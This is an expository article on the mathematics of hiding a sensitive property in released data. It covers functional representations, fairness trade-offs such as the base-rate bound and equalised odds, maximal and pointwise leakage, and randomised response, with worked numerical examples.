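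*Structure and Complexity of Perfect Functional Representations* (Coban, Shkel and Telatar, 2026) gives the exact optimum for a property A with two values. The publisher releases two values of X, the one it takes under the actual A and one it might have taken under the other. The publisher draws the second so that the two match as often as possible. They still differ with probability r, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities). The reader learns X when the values match, but otherwise still has to work out which one is real, which is as hard as guessing A. The remaining uncertainty about X is therefore r·H(A), and the release keeps H(X) − r·H(A) bits about X.

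For the noisy coin, r is 0.8. The release reveals X 20% of the time and otherwise reveals only that X agrees with A. This keeps 0.2 bits, while a rule without access to A keeps none. In the four-value example, r is about 0.36, and access to A raises the best possible release from 0.915 bits to about 1.39, still below the ceiling of 1.62.

When the property itself contains many bits, H(A|X) may be a very loose bound on the shortfall. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, show that some Z does much better, with a shortfall of at most

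log₂(I(A;X) + 1) + 4 bits.

The construction gives each possible value x a random time t(x), drawn from an exponential distribution independently of A. In group a, the value with the smallest t(x)/P(x|a) wins. Because the times are exponential, each x wins with probability exactly P(x|a). The publisher, who knows both a and x, draws a set of times under which x wins in group a, and releases the times.

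Readers who don't know the group can't be sure which value won, but they can rank the values by t(x)/P(x), and the winner is usually near the top. Li and El Gamal prove that the average of log₂(rank) is at most I(A;X) + 1.54. Describing the rank takes only slightly more bits than this, so H(X|Z) exceeds I(A;X) by at most the logarithm plus the constant. Subtracting H(X|Z) from H(X) gives the result.

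In *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (November 2026), Li tightened the bound by proving that the shortfall can always be less than log₂(I(A;X) + 2) + 1. If the data reveal 1,000 bits about the property, the publisher must give up those 1,000 bits and at most 11 more, where the 2017 bound allowed 14. Li also showed that, for large I(A;X), the best possible guarantee that depends only on I(A;X) is about log₂ I(A;X) + 0.08.

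These bounds are useless for a single yes-or-no property, since the shortfall is at most 1 bit anyway. They become useful when the publisher handles many records together. With 1,000 independent copies of the noisy coin, releasing each separately keeps 200 bits in total. The ceiling is 469 bits, and by Li's bound a joint release falls short of it by at most about 10, so it can keep more than 450. The race proves that such a release exists, but nobody could run it in this form, because it would need a separate time for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible data sets.

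### Which data reach the ceiling?

Zamani and colleagues prove that seeing A brings no advantage exactly when a rule without access to A can reach the ceiling. Coban and colleagues work out which data allow this. Whether the data allow it depends only on P(X|A), the distribution of the data within each group, and not on how common the groups are.

The release can reach the ceiling only if all groups that can produce a value x produce it with the same probability. At the ceiling, each output z can come from only one value within any group. So if x can lead to z, then P(z|a) = P(x|a) · P(z|x) for every group a that can produce x. Perfect hiding makes P(z|a) the same for all groups, and P(z|x) doesn't depend on the group, so P(x|a) must also be the same. Groups that share no values meet this condition automatically, but overlapping groups meet it only if their probabilities for the shared values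 happen to match exactly.

If either A or X has only two values, the condition is also sufficient. With three of each it may not be:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Group 2 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Group 3 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

To reach the ceiling, every output must combine values of X so that each group can produce exactly one of them. No combination does this here, because some group can't produce any given single value, and some group can produce both values in any pair. The ceiling is 1 bit, but if the groups are equally common, the best rule that sees A keeps only two-thirds of a bit, and a rule that sees only X keeps nothing.

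For larger tables, Coban and colleagues use a linear program to look for a suitable set of such combinations. They also prove that deciding whether the ceiling is attainable is NP-complete, even if every group has only three equally likely values. The proof converts the problem of colouring a network with three colours, so that no two linked points match, into a question about hiding. The difficulty comes from the number of groups. If that number is fixed, their algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the number of values of X, so this difficulty doesn't arise for a property with few values, such as gender or religion.

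## What does hiding cost when a particular task must still be done?

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* measures usefulness in bits because concept erasure has no specific task in view. A lender predicting which applicants will repay a loan has a specific task, and cares how often the predictions are wrong. Let Y be the correct answer (1 if the person will repay, 0 if not) and let Ŷ be a prediction of Y made from the release Z. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1. If two groups have different base rates, Y carries information about the group, so no one can predict Y perfectly from a release that hides the group.

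### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, work out how large the errors must be. If A has two values and Z is independent of A, then

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the base rates in the two groups and Err₁ and Err₂ are the shares of each group for which the prediction is wrong.

To prove the bound, let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction. If a group receives more positive predictions than it has positive members, at least the excess must be mistakes, and the same goes for a shortfall. So Err₁ ≥ |p₁ − q₁| and Err₂ ≥ |p₂ − q₂|. Since Ŷ comes from Z alone, it is independent of A, so q₁ and q₂ are the same number q. The distance from p₁ to p₂ is at most the distance from p₁ to q plus the distance from q to p₂, so Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

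The proof requires only that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate, a condition called demographic parity. The bound therefore also applies to someone who sees all the data, including A, but chooses predictions that satisfy demographic parity.

Suppose 60 of the 100 people in group 1 and 20 of the 100 people in group 2 would repay. The smallest possible numbers of errors are as follows.

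| Predicted to repay, in each group | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The total is always 40, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. A publisher who can tell from X who will repay and which group they belong to can achieve any row by releasing the prediction. With poorer data, the total may be higher. For example, if X consists only of Y, it is a binary variable correlated with A, so a rule that uses only X has to discard everything to hide the group. The best remaining prediction is that nobody will repay, which is wrong for 60 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2.

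The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. If group 2 makes up a tenth of the population, the predictions in the last row are wrong for only 4% of people, but all of them are in group 2.

In the extreme case, Y equals A, so the base rates are 100% and 0%. The two error rates of any prediction independent of A then add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss. The release may still carry up to H(X|A) bits about the data, but none of them helps with this task.

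### When the hiding is imperfect

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for releases that leak:

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − d,

where d is the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of Z. If d is 0.1, the lender's error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points instead of 40. The bound still holds if d is instead the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions, which is never larger than the total variation distance. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) treats this compromise as a design problem, in which the publisher keeps as much information as possible about a named task while limiting the dependence on A.

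Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on the Adult data set, which comes from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. They trained one neural network to predict income and a second to identify the person's gender from the first network's internal representation. A weight set how strongly the training penalised the first network when the second succeeded. The last column below is the base-rate gap of 19.7 points minus the gap in positive predictions.

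| Weight on hiding | Overall error (%) | Sum of the groups' error rates (%) | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Lower bound on the sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

The results are consistent with the bound but do not test it closely, because the errors were well above the minimum throughout. The gap fell from 18.9 points to 3.2 while overall error rose by less than one point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then reduced the gap by a further 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of error. For comparison, predicting that nobody earned $50,000 would have been wrong about 25% of the time.

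More data would not remove all of the loss. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) distinguishes between the error from estimating a model on a finite sample and the error from the chosen balance between fairness and usefulness. The estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, but the other error can remain even for the best model at that balance.

### Worst-case readers

A publisher may also want to know how well the best possible reader could infer A from the release. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, define a reader's advantage as the difference between how often the reader guesses "group 1" for members of group 1 and for members of group 2. The largest possible advantage is 0 under perfect hiding and 1 if the release identifies everyone's group.

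They also give a minimum for how often any reader must be wrong about a binary A. If a reader is wrong with probability e, then H(A|Z) can be at most the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Turning this around gives

e ≥ H(A|Z) / (2 · log₂(6/H(A|Z))).

The error rate this simplified formula guarantees can be well below the actual one. If A is a fair coin toss and the release hides it perfectly, H(A|Z) is 1 bit and every reader is wrong half the time, but the formula guarantees only that they are wrong at least 19% of the time. It also holds only if the reader has no other source of information about A.

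For the task itself, Zhao and colleagues prove that

Err₁ + Err₂ ≥ ½ · (√J − √Adv)²,

provided that Adv, the largest possible advantage, is no greater than J. Here J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of Y, which runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. In the loan example, J is about 0.125, so with perfect hiding the error rates must add up to at least 6 percentage points. The base-rate bound gives 40. Since the largest advantage is the same quantity as the total variation distance d, the base-rate bound already covers worst-case readers, and it is always at least as strong.

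The experiments compared nine methods on the Adult data and on 23,705 face photographs. In general, the methods that leaked least made more errors on the task. Methods based on differential privacy, which add random noise to protect individual records, tended either to destroy the useful information along with the property or to preserve both. One of the more successful methods alternated between training the release and training a reader to attack it. Its results on the Adult data, with a moderate weight on hiding, were as follows.

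| Property to hide | Share of the larger group | Reader's accuracy, before and after | Income accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 68% | 74.1% → 66.3% | 85.0% → 84.8% |
| Age (over 35 or not) | 55% | 71.9% → 54.2% | 84.7% → 84.7% |
| Education (college or not) | 55% | 70.9% → 60.4% | 84.9% → 85.0% |

Hiding seems to barely reduce performance on the task here, but, as with the health reports earlier, a reader who is right no more often than if it always guessed the larger group may still learn a lot. The researchers also could not calculate H(A|Z), so they based the paper's guaranteed minimum error rates on the loss of the best reader they had trained. Apart from sampling error, this loss can only overestimate H(A|Z), so a better reader might be wrong less often than the supposed minimum.

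### Why measured accuracy falls

The base-rate bound limits accuracy only on tasks correlated with A. Even then, lower accuracy does not necessarily mean the release has lost anything else of value.

Suppose the lender knows nothing useful about applicants except their group, and the groups are equally large. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 2. It is wrong for 40% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 30% overall. Once the release hides the group, the best rule is to reject everyone, which is wrong 40% of the time. Accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, and all of the lost accuracy came from judging people by their group. The fall is the intended result if the publisher wanted to prevent such judgments, but it is a real loss if A is a patient's sex and the task is to diagnose a disease that is much more common in one sex.

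In *Fair Representation*, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) varied the correlation between a hidden attribute and a task. They used images of an object mounted on a mechanical arm, hid the object's colour, and then predicted its shape, its size and the colour of the background. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the two values of a label, so guessing scores 50%. When the attributes were independent, hiding the object's colour reduced balanced accuracy for that colour from 93.5% to 50.7%. Balanced accuracy rose from 80.4% to 84.6% for shape and from 80.5% to 86.8% for size, and fell from 98.6% to 96.1% for the background. As they made shape more correlated with the hidden colour, accuracy on shape fell, while accuracy on the other two tasks changed only slightly.

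Face recognition is a harder case because knowing who is in a photograph normally also reveals their gender. When Shen and colleagues trained a face representation to hide gender, the closest match was the right person 34.3% of the time, down from 49.9%. Their strongest reader still identified gender with 75.7% balanced accuracy, down from 97.3%.

### Can one release serve every future task?

Publishers often do not know how others will use a release, so they want one that is safe for any task. This is possible if the population stays the same and the aim is demographic parity, because when Z is independent of A, so is every prediction anyone makes from Z. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) develops a practical version of this approach, with guarantees intended to hold across later tasks and models. The drawback of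 making a release safe for every task is that the base-rate bound then applies to every task.

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues nevertheless call the search for a general-purpose fair release "basically a futile effort" in *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021). They count a release as fair only if every classifier that could be built from it is fair, even one built by someone who wants to discriminate. Their theorems cover several definitions of fairness and differ in what can change between tasks.

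Lechner and colleagues prove that any release that isn't constant will fail demographic parity on some population. The monarch-and-performer release hides gender when all four words are equally common, but in a text whose only such words are *king* and *actress*, "monarch" always means male. The general proof works the same way, using a population made up only of people from one group who receive one output and people from the other group who receive a different one.

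Lechner and colleagues describe a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, when the training data contained 10,000 and 20,000. As with the word release, this change in the groups' sizes does no harm by itself. Harm requires a change in the mix of people within at least one group, and small changes do limited damage. For example, if each group's distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.02, a release that used to hide the group perfectly can produce a gap in positive predictions of at most 4 percentage points.

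Equalised odds is a different definition that allows predictions to depend on A, but only through Y. The two groups must have the same false-positive rate and the same false-negative rate. A perfect predictor satisfies this whatever the base rates.

Hiding A completely does not guarantee equalised odds, even if the population never changes. Suppose the task is to pick out the words *king* and *actress*, and someone answers "yes" whenever the release is "monarch". The answers are right for both masculine words and wrong for both feminine ones. The same trick works against any classifier that gives both answers within each group: choose a task whose labels agree with the classifier in one group and disagree with it in the other. (Lechner and colleagues state this result for a fixed population, but their published proof changes the population.)

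*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports that, in practice, a property can be hard for linear readers to predict overall but easier for readers trained separately on each value of the task label.

### Two tasks on the same data

The king-and-actress task is contrived, and nobody could do it accurately from the release. The main theorem of Lechner and colleagues concerns two different tasks on the same population, both of which readers can do perfectly from the release. Every classifier can then satisfy equalised odds for both tasks only if the groups have the same base rate in each task.

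For example, suppose one lender wants to know who will repay at all, and another wants to know who will repay early. In group 1, 60 of 100 people will repay, 30 of them early. In group 2, 20 of 100 will repay, 10 early. If a release answers both questions, someone can use the answer to the first as a prediction for the second. Among people who will not repay early, this gives a false positive for 30 of 70 in group 1 (43%) but only 10 of 90 in group 2 (11%).

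To see why this always happens, call the two labels F and G. Since the release reveals both, someone can use either one to predict the other, and both predictions must satisfy equalised odds. Among people with G = 1, the ratio of F = 1 to F = 0 must therefore be the same in both groups, and likewise among people with G = 0. Among people with F = 1, the ratio of G = 1 to G = 0 must also be the same in both groups. If all four combinations of F and G occur, these ratios fix their relative sizes, so each combination must make up the same share of both groups, and the base rates match. The published theorem omits one exception, a pair of exact opposites such as "will repay" and "will not repay", but these are really a single task.

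The result depends heavily on requiring even misuse to be fair. A lender that uses the answer meant for its own question makes no mistakes and so satisfies equalised odds.

When the groups' base rates differ, no release can guarantee predictive rate parity for every possible reader, even for a single task. Predictive rate parity means that, among people who receive the same prediction, the same share of each group has Y = 1. A reader can ignore the release and predict "yes" for everybody, and those shares are then the groups' base rates.

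### What a publisher can still guarantee

If the base rates match and X determines Y, hiding A does not reduce accuracy, because the publisher can release Y itself. If X does not fully determine Y, hiding A can reduce accuracy even when the base rates match. Suppose half of each group is ill and X is the result of a medical test. In group 1 the test is always right, while in group 2 it is positive for 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people. The test is then positive for 50% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. A rule that uses only this binary X must again discard all the information in X to hide the group.

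Hiding can also help to equalise the groups' error rates, a goal called accuracy parity. Zhao and Gordon prove that the difference between the two error rates is at most the sum of three quantities: the total variation distance between the groups' data, the errors that even the best predictor for each group would make, and a measure of how often the groups' best decision rules disagree. When predictions are made from Z, perfect hiding makes the first quantity zero but may increase the other two, which then depend on what Z still reveals about Y. If all three are zero, the same rule determines Y from Z in both groups, so their base rates must be equal. In the loan example, a release can hide the group perfectly and still produce error rates of 40% and 0%. In the Adult experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates barely changed, from 11.5 points without hiding to 11.2 at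 the highest weight.

A publisher who knows the task in advance can avoid the base-rate bound by hiding A only among people with the same Y. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) shows that every classifier built from such a release satisfies equalised odds and has a gap in positive predictions no larger than the gap in base rates. But the release may reveal as much about A as Y does. If the two groups of borrowers are equally large, learning that someone will repay raises the probability that they belong to group 1 from 50% to 75%.

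For tasks that the publisher does not know about, Shen and colleagues offer a partial guarantee. Suppose Z is independent of A and determines Y. The people with Y = 1 are then those with certain values of Z, and these values occur in the same proportions in both groups. Z is therefore independent of A among these people. The same holds for people with Y = 0, so every classifier that uses only Z satisfies equalised odds. If Z only nearly hides A and only nearly determines Y, seven measures of unfairness are at most a constant times the larger of the two shortfalls. They calculate the worst case for each measure with a linear program.

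This does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because Shen and colleagues assume a fixed population, and their exact guarantee requires equal base rates. They also give no guarantee for tasks that the release predicts poorly. They argue that this matters less because nobody is likely to deploy inaccurate predictions. That seems optimistic, since someone who wants to discriminate may not care about accuracy.

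The guarantees can also be too weak to be useful when base rates differ. On the Adult data, balanced accuracy fell from 84.6% to 57.3% for predicting gender and from 81.1% to 68.1% for predicting income. The gap between the shares of high-earning men and women whom the classifier correctly identified fell from 9.6 points to 3.8, but the guaranteed limit on that gap was 100 points, the largest gap possible. In the image experiment with independent attributes, the guaranteed limits on the average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 32 points across tasks, while the actual gaps were 1 point or less.

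## What if it is not known which property the reader wants?

So far, the publisher has known which property to hide, but often nobody knows what readers will look for. For example, Secure Shell, a program for controlling a distant computer, sends each keystroke over the network as soon as the user types it. An eavesdropper can't read the keystrokes but can see when they were sent. Issa and colleagues cite an attack that used such timings to shrink the search for a password by a factor of at least 250. Other eavesdroppers might want to learn something other than the password. Similarly, a phone network's location records could reveal someone's home address, workplace or politics.

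### Maximal leakage

Let U be whatever the reader wants to guess. U can be any function of X with finitely many values, including a random one, since keystroke timings, for example, make some passwords likelier without settling which one the user typed. The only other requirement is that whatever Z reveals about U comes through X. Issa and colleagues define the maximal leakage from X to Z as

L(X→Z) = log₂ of the largest value, over all U, of (chance of guessing U with Z) / (chance of guessing U without Z).

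If the maximal leakage is 3 bits, for example, the release can make a reader at most eight times as likely to guess right. A reader who had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a password would then have at most an eight-in-a-million chance.

The health reports from the first section show why U has to include random functions. Those reports were right with probability 0.8, and they didn't help anyone guess who was ill. But suppose a hospital puts the 1,000 people on ten wards of 100, with all the ill people on one ward, and a reader wants to guess a patient's ward. The reader can guess the ill people's ward after an "ill" report and any other ward after a "healthy" one. These guesses are right for 80 of the 100 ill people and for a ninth of the 720 healthy people with a "healthy" report, which is another 80. The reader's success rate rises from 10% without the report to 16% with it, so the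 maximal leakage is at least log₂ 1.6, or 0.68 bits.

It is also no more than that, because Issa and colleagues prove that

L(X→Z) = log₂ Σ max P(z|x),

where the sum runs over the outputs z and the maximum is over the possible values x. For the health reports the sum is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

No target can exceed this bound. For any target U and output z, the probability that the output is z and U equals u is the sum of P(x,u) · P(z|x) over the values of X. This is at most P(u) · max P(z|x), because no P(z|x) exceeds the largest one. P(u) is at most the chance of guessing U correctly without the release, so summing over the outputs gives the bound.

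We can construct a target U that reaches the bound by splitting each value of X into equally likely pieces, as the hospital split the healthy people into nine wards, and letting U be the piece. If the probabilities don't divide evenly, each value can have one smaller piece left over. A reader who sees z does best to guess a full piece of the value x with the largest P(z|x). If each full piece has probability p, the reader is right with probability p · Σ max P(z|x), compared with p without the release.

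The formula also shows that a publisher can hide every function of X completely only by releasing no information about X. For each output z, the largest P(z|x) is at least the average, P(z), so the sum is at least 1. It equals 1 only if the probability of each output is the same for every value of X, which makes Z independent of X. A publisher who releases anything useful can therefore promise only to limit how much readers learn.

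### A release that hides A but leaks about X

The release built from Rassouli and Gündüz's four-value example hides A completely. Its three outputs have largest probabilities of 0.942, 1 and 1, and the logarithm of their sum, 2.942, is the maximal leakage of 1.56 bits mentioned earlier.

Suppose the release concerns one of eight equally likely people, and X is the town where that person lives. Four live in town 1, two in town 2, and one each in towns 3 and 4, which matches the probabilities in the example. The effect of the release depends on what the reader wants to guess.

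| Target | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The property A | 53.75% | 53.75% | 1 |
| The town | 50% | 72.1% | 1.44 |
| The person | 12.5% | 36.8% | 2.94 |

Maximal leakage depends on which values of X can occur but not on how common each one is, which is useful because publishers often don't know the frequencies. A release with k possible outputs can leak at most log₂ k bits, and a rule without randomness leaks exactly that much if it can produce all k. The monarch-and-performer release therefore leaks 1 bit, though none of it is about gender.

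Issa and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the reader chooses the target after seeing the release, makes several guesses, or only needs a guess that is close. It also holds for readers who value some correct guesses more than others, as long as no reward is negative. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) extends the bound to rewards that depend on how much probability the reader gave to the right answer.

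The bound doesn't limit how far a reader can reduce a loss, however. Suppose a burglar wants to pick a town where the person does not live. Without the release, the best choice is town 3 or 4, which is wrong one time in eight. Every output of the release rules out at least one town, so a burglar who sees it can always choose correctly. This cuts the risk of error from 12.5% to zero, but it raises the chance of success only from 87.5% to 100%, which is well within the bound.

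*Bounds on inference* (Calmon, Varia and colleagues, 2013) offers a different approach for when the joint distribution of X and Z is unknown. It uses the distribution of X and a limit on some measure of dependence, such as mutual information, to calculate a minimum error rate for guessing any deterministic function of X with a given number of values. This doesn't cover the ward example, because the ward is not a deterministic function of the patient's condition.

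### Why mutual information misleads

The gap between mutual information and the chance of a correct guess can be enormous. The comparison below uses the two programs from Smith's example in the first section, where the secret is a 64-bit number.

| | Publishes multiples of 8 | Publishes last nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 8.17 bits | 9 bits |
| Chance of guessing the number | 1/8 | 2⁻⁵⁵ |
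| Maximal leakage | 61 bits | 9 bits |

In general, if the number has 8n binary digits and the second program publishes the last n + 1, the mutual information is about n + 0.17 bits for the first program and n + 1 bits for the second. The chance of guessing the number is 1/8 with the first program and 2⁻⁷ⁿ⁺¹ with the second. For an 800-bit number, the mutual informations still differ by less than one bit, but the chances of guessing are 1/8 and 2⁻⁶⁹⁹.

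Mutual information averages logarithms, so revealing all 64 bits of a number one time in eight adds only 8 bits to the average. But the chance of guessing the number correctly is an average of probabilities, so revealing it that often makes the chance at least 1/8, however long the number is.

Mutual information is never larger than maximal leakage but can be far smaller. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Z matches it 51% of the time. The maximal leakage is about 0.029 bits, roughly 100 times the mutual information of about 0.0003 bits. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of a match approaches 50%. *Bounds on Maximal Leakage over Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes an adjustable family of measures with mutual information at one end and maximal leakage at the other.

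### Noise or rounding?

Adding random noise can be a poor way to protect data whose uses are unknown, as measured by maximal leakage. Issa and colleagues show that the maximal leakage is infinite if X can be any real number and the publisher adds independent noise with a continuous distribution. A reader might want to know which of many widely separated ranges contains X, and noise of a fixed size hardly obscures that.

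Their analysis of keystroke timings allows a more practical comparison. Suppose someone types five keys a second on average, at random moments. One way to disguise the timings is to hold the keystrokes in a queue that releases them after random delays. With an average delay of half a second, this leaks about 10 bits per second. Another is to send the keystrokes in a batch once a second, which also delays them by half a second on average. If a batch can contain at most 15 keystrokes, an eavesdropper learns only a number from 0 to 15 each second, which is 4 bits. Any further keystrokes in that second are lost, but this happens in fewer than one batch in 2,000.

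### Limiting what each output reveals

Maximal leakage is an average over the outputs, so a publisher can meet a limit on it even if a rare output reveals everything. *Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three equally likely values. One release always outputs a for value 1, a or b with equal probability for value 2, and b or c with equal probability for value 3. Another release reports the true value two-thirds of the time and each wrong value one-sixth of the time. Both have a maximal leakage of 1 bit. But output c of the first release, which occurs one time in six, proves that the value is 3, while no output of the second makes any value more than two-thirds likely.

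Pointwise maximal leakage measures each output separately:

ℓ(X→z) = log₂ max P(x|z)/P(x),

where the maximum is again over x. This is the largest factor by which seeing that particular z can raise the chance of guessing any U, expressed in bits. *Context-aware Privacy Bounds for Linear Queries* (2026) defines the same quantity by a reader's expected payoff instead of the chance of a correct guess, and Saeidian and colleagues prove that the two definitions are equivalent.

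For the release about the eight people, the outputs differ widely:

| Output | How often it occurs | Best guess of the person | Chance of being right | Pointwise leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 69.8% | Anyone in town 1 | 16.9% | 0.43 bits |
| Z = 2 | 15.4% | The resident of town 3 | 81.3% | 2.70 bits |
| Z = 3 | 14.8% | The resident of town 4 | 84.4% | 2.75 bits |

Most of the time the release barely helps to identify the person, but it almost completely exposes the residents of towns 3 and 4. The average factor of 2.94 does not reflect their risk.

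A publisher can require the pointwise leakage to stay below a limit for every output, or only with high probability. Merging outputs can break the weaker requirement, even though it reveals nothing new. Suppose the publisher promises that outputs which raise some chance more than fourfold occur at most 1% of the time, and the only such output raises a chance eightfold and occurs exactly 1% of the time. Merging it with an output that occurs 0.5% of the time creates one that still raises that chance more than fivefold but occurs 1.5% of the time, which breaks the promise. Saeidian and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version that also covers anything a reader could compute from the release.

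### Local differential privacy

Pointwise leakage depends on how common each value of X is. A publisher who doesn't want to rely on this can use local differential privacy, which requires that

P(z|x) ≤ e^ε · P(z|x′)

for every output z and every two values x and x′. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, describe this as a kind of plausible deniability, because any output is nearly as likely to have come from one value as from any other when ε is small.

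The definition also limits what a reader can learn about every yes-or-no property of X. Call the property B. By Bayes' rule, seeing z multiplies the odds that B is true by

P(z|B true) / P(z|B false).

The numerator is an average of P(z|x) over the values of X, weighted by how likely each value is when B is true. The denominator averages the same numbers with different weights. Both averages lie between the smallest and largest P(z|x), which differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the odds can rise or fall by at most that factor for any property and any distribution of X. No smaller limit holds for every reader. If P(z|x) and P(z|x′) differ by the full factor of e^ε, the odds change by exactly that factor for a reader who already knows that X is either x or x′.

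Issa and colleagues prove that ε is the largest pointwise leakage that any distribution of X could produce (in natural units, where 1 bit is about 0.69). So local differential privacy is the strictest of the three measures. A release can't satisfy it for any finite ε if an output is possible for some values of X and impossible for others. The monarch-and-performer release fails because "monarch" rules out *actor* and *actress*.

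### Randomised response

The oldest method of this kind comes from survey research. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to reduce "evasive answer bias", his term for people's tendency to dodge embarrassing questions. In one version, each person privately spins a spinner, then gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have used an illegal drug. On average, the answers are as follows.

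| | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used the drug | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Has not | 225 | 675 | 900 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

A true "yes" is three times as likely as a true "no" to produce the answer "yes", so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. Before the answer, the odds that a given person has used the drug are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. They rise to 1 to 3 (25%) after a "yes" and fall to 1 to 27 (about 3.6%) after a "no".

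The maximal leakage is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.585 bits. The pointwise leakage of a "yes" is higher, at log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, because a "yes" makes drug use 2.5 times as likely as it was before the answer. If drug use were rarer, this factor would be closer to 3, but never above it.

No single answer is reliable, but the researcher can estimate how common drug use is. The expected share of "yes" answers is one quarter plus half the true share, so the researcher doubles the observed share and subtracts one half. Here that gives 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, the true share.

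Randomising the answers makes the variance of this estimate about 9.3 times what it would be if everyone answered truthfully, so 1,000 randomised answers give about as precise an estimate as 107 truthful ones. If half of the people had used the drug, 1,000 randomised answers would give as precise an estimate as 250 truthful ones.

Stronger privacy requires many more people for the same precision. Duchi and colleagues prove that, when ε is below 1, any locally private method reduces the effective sample size from n to at most about ε²n, ignoring constant factors. For many problems that involve estimating d quantities, it falls to about ε²n/d. With ε = 0.1, randomised response needs a million people to estimate a 50% share as precisely as about 2,500 truthful answers would. A cleverer survey design can't avoid this loss, because *Local Privacy and Minimax Bounds* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright,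 2013) shows that randomised response is an optimal way to run such a survey.

The protection also weakens if the researcher keeps asking. Two answers with separate spins can change the odds by a factor of 9, and five answers by a factor of 243. Saeidian and colleagues cite a finding that Apple's use of local differential privacy had a small ε for each item collected, but that the total could reach 16 per day. At that level the odds could change by a factor of nearly nine million, which is hardly a limit at all. (Differential privacy for databases, which the next section discusses, needs less noise because a trusted publisher sees the true data first.)

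### Which secrets does a graded promise protect?

A limit on pointwise leakage protects secrets that are hard to guess. If no output leaks more than 3 bits, a reader with a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing an account number still has at most an eight-in-a-billion chance after seeing the release. But the same limit allows the release to reveal a fifty-fifty property outright, since doing so only doubles the reader's chance of guessing it.

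In *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2023) treat this as a sensible division between privacy and usefulness. They measure how hard a feature of the data is to guess by its min-entropy, log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of its most likely value. In their model, a release is useful because it discloses features with low min-entropy, such as facts true of nearly everyone in a population, and private because it hides features with high min-entropy, such as details that would single someone out.

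This division works well for statistics about a population but poorly for properties like gender, politics or illness, which have few values and are easy to guess. Local differential privacy protects these. If it lets the odds change by at most a factor of 3, a property that was 50% likely stays between 25% and 75% likely.

A publisher can also combine this limit with perfect hiding of one named property. In the four-value example, suppose the publisher sends the original release a quarter of the time and otherwise draws one of the three outputs at random, with the same overall frequencies but without looking at X. Readers can't tell which happened. A is still completely hidden, and the odds of any other yes-or-no property can change by a factor of at most 3.25. But the information about X falls from 0.915 bits to about 0.06.

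## What if the reader already knows something else?

Perfect hiding can fail once a reader has side information, as the two-vote release from the first section shows. If the votes A and W are written as 0 or 1, the release Z is their XOR, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. Then I(A;Z) = 0, but I(A;Z|W) = 1 bit.

The monarch-and-performer release has the same weakness. Suppose a reader already knows that the word is either *king* or *actress*. That alone reveals nothing about its gender, but if the release is "monarch", the reader learns that the word is *king* and therefore male.

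A publisher who knows what W is can make Z independent of A for each value of W. But no useful release can achieve this for every possible W. Suppose X determines A, as in the word example. If the release carries information about X, some output z is more likely for one value of X than for another. If these two values have different A, a reader who has narrowed X down to them learns something about A from z. If they have the same A, any value with a different A must produce z at a different rate from at least one of them, and a reader who has narrowed X down to that pair learns something about A. So every release that carries information about X leaks information about A to some reader.

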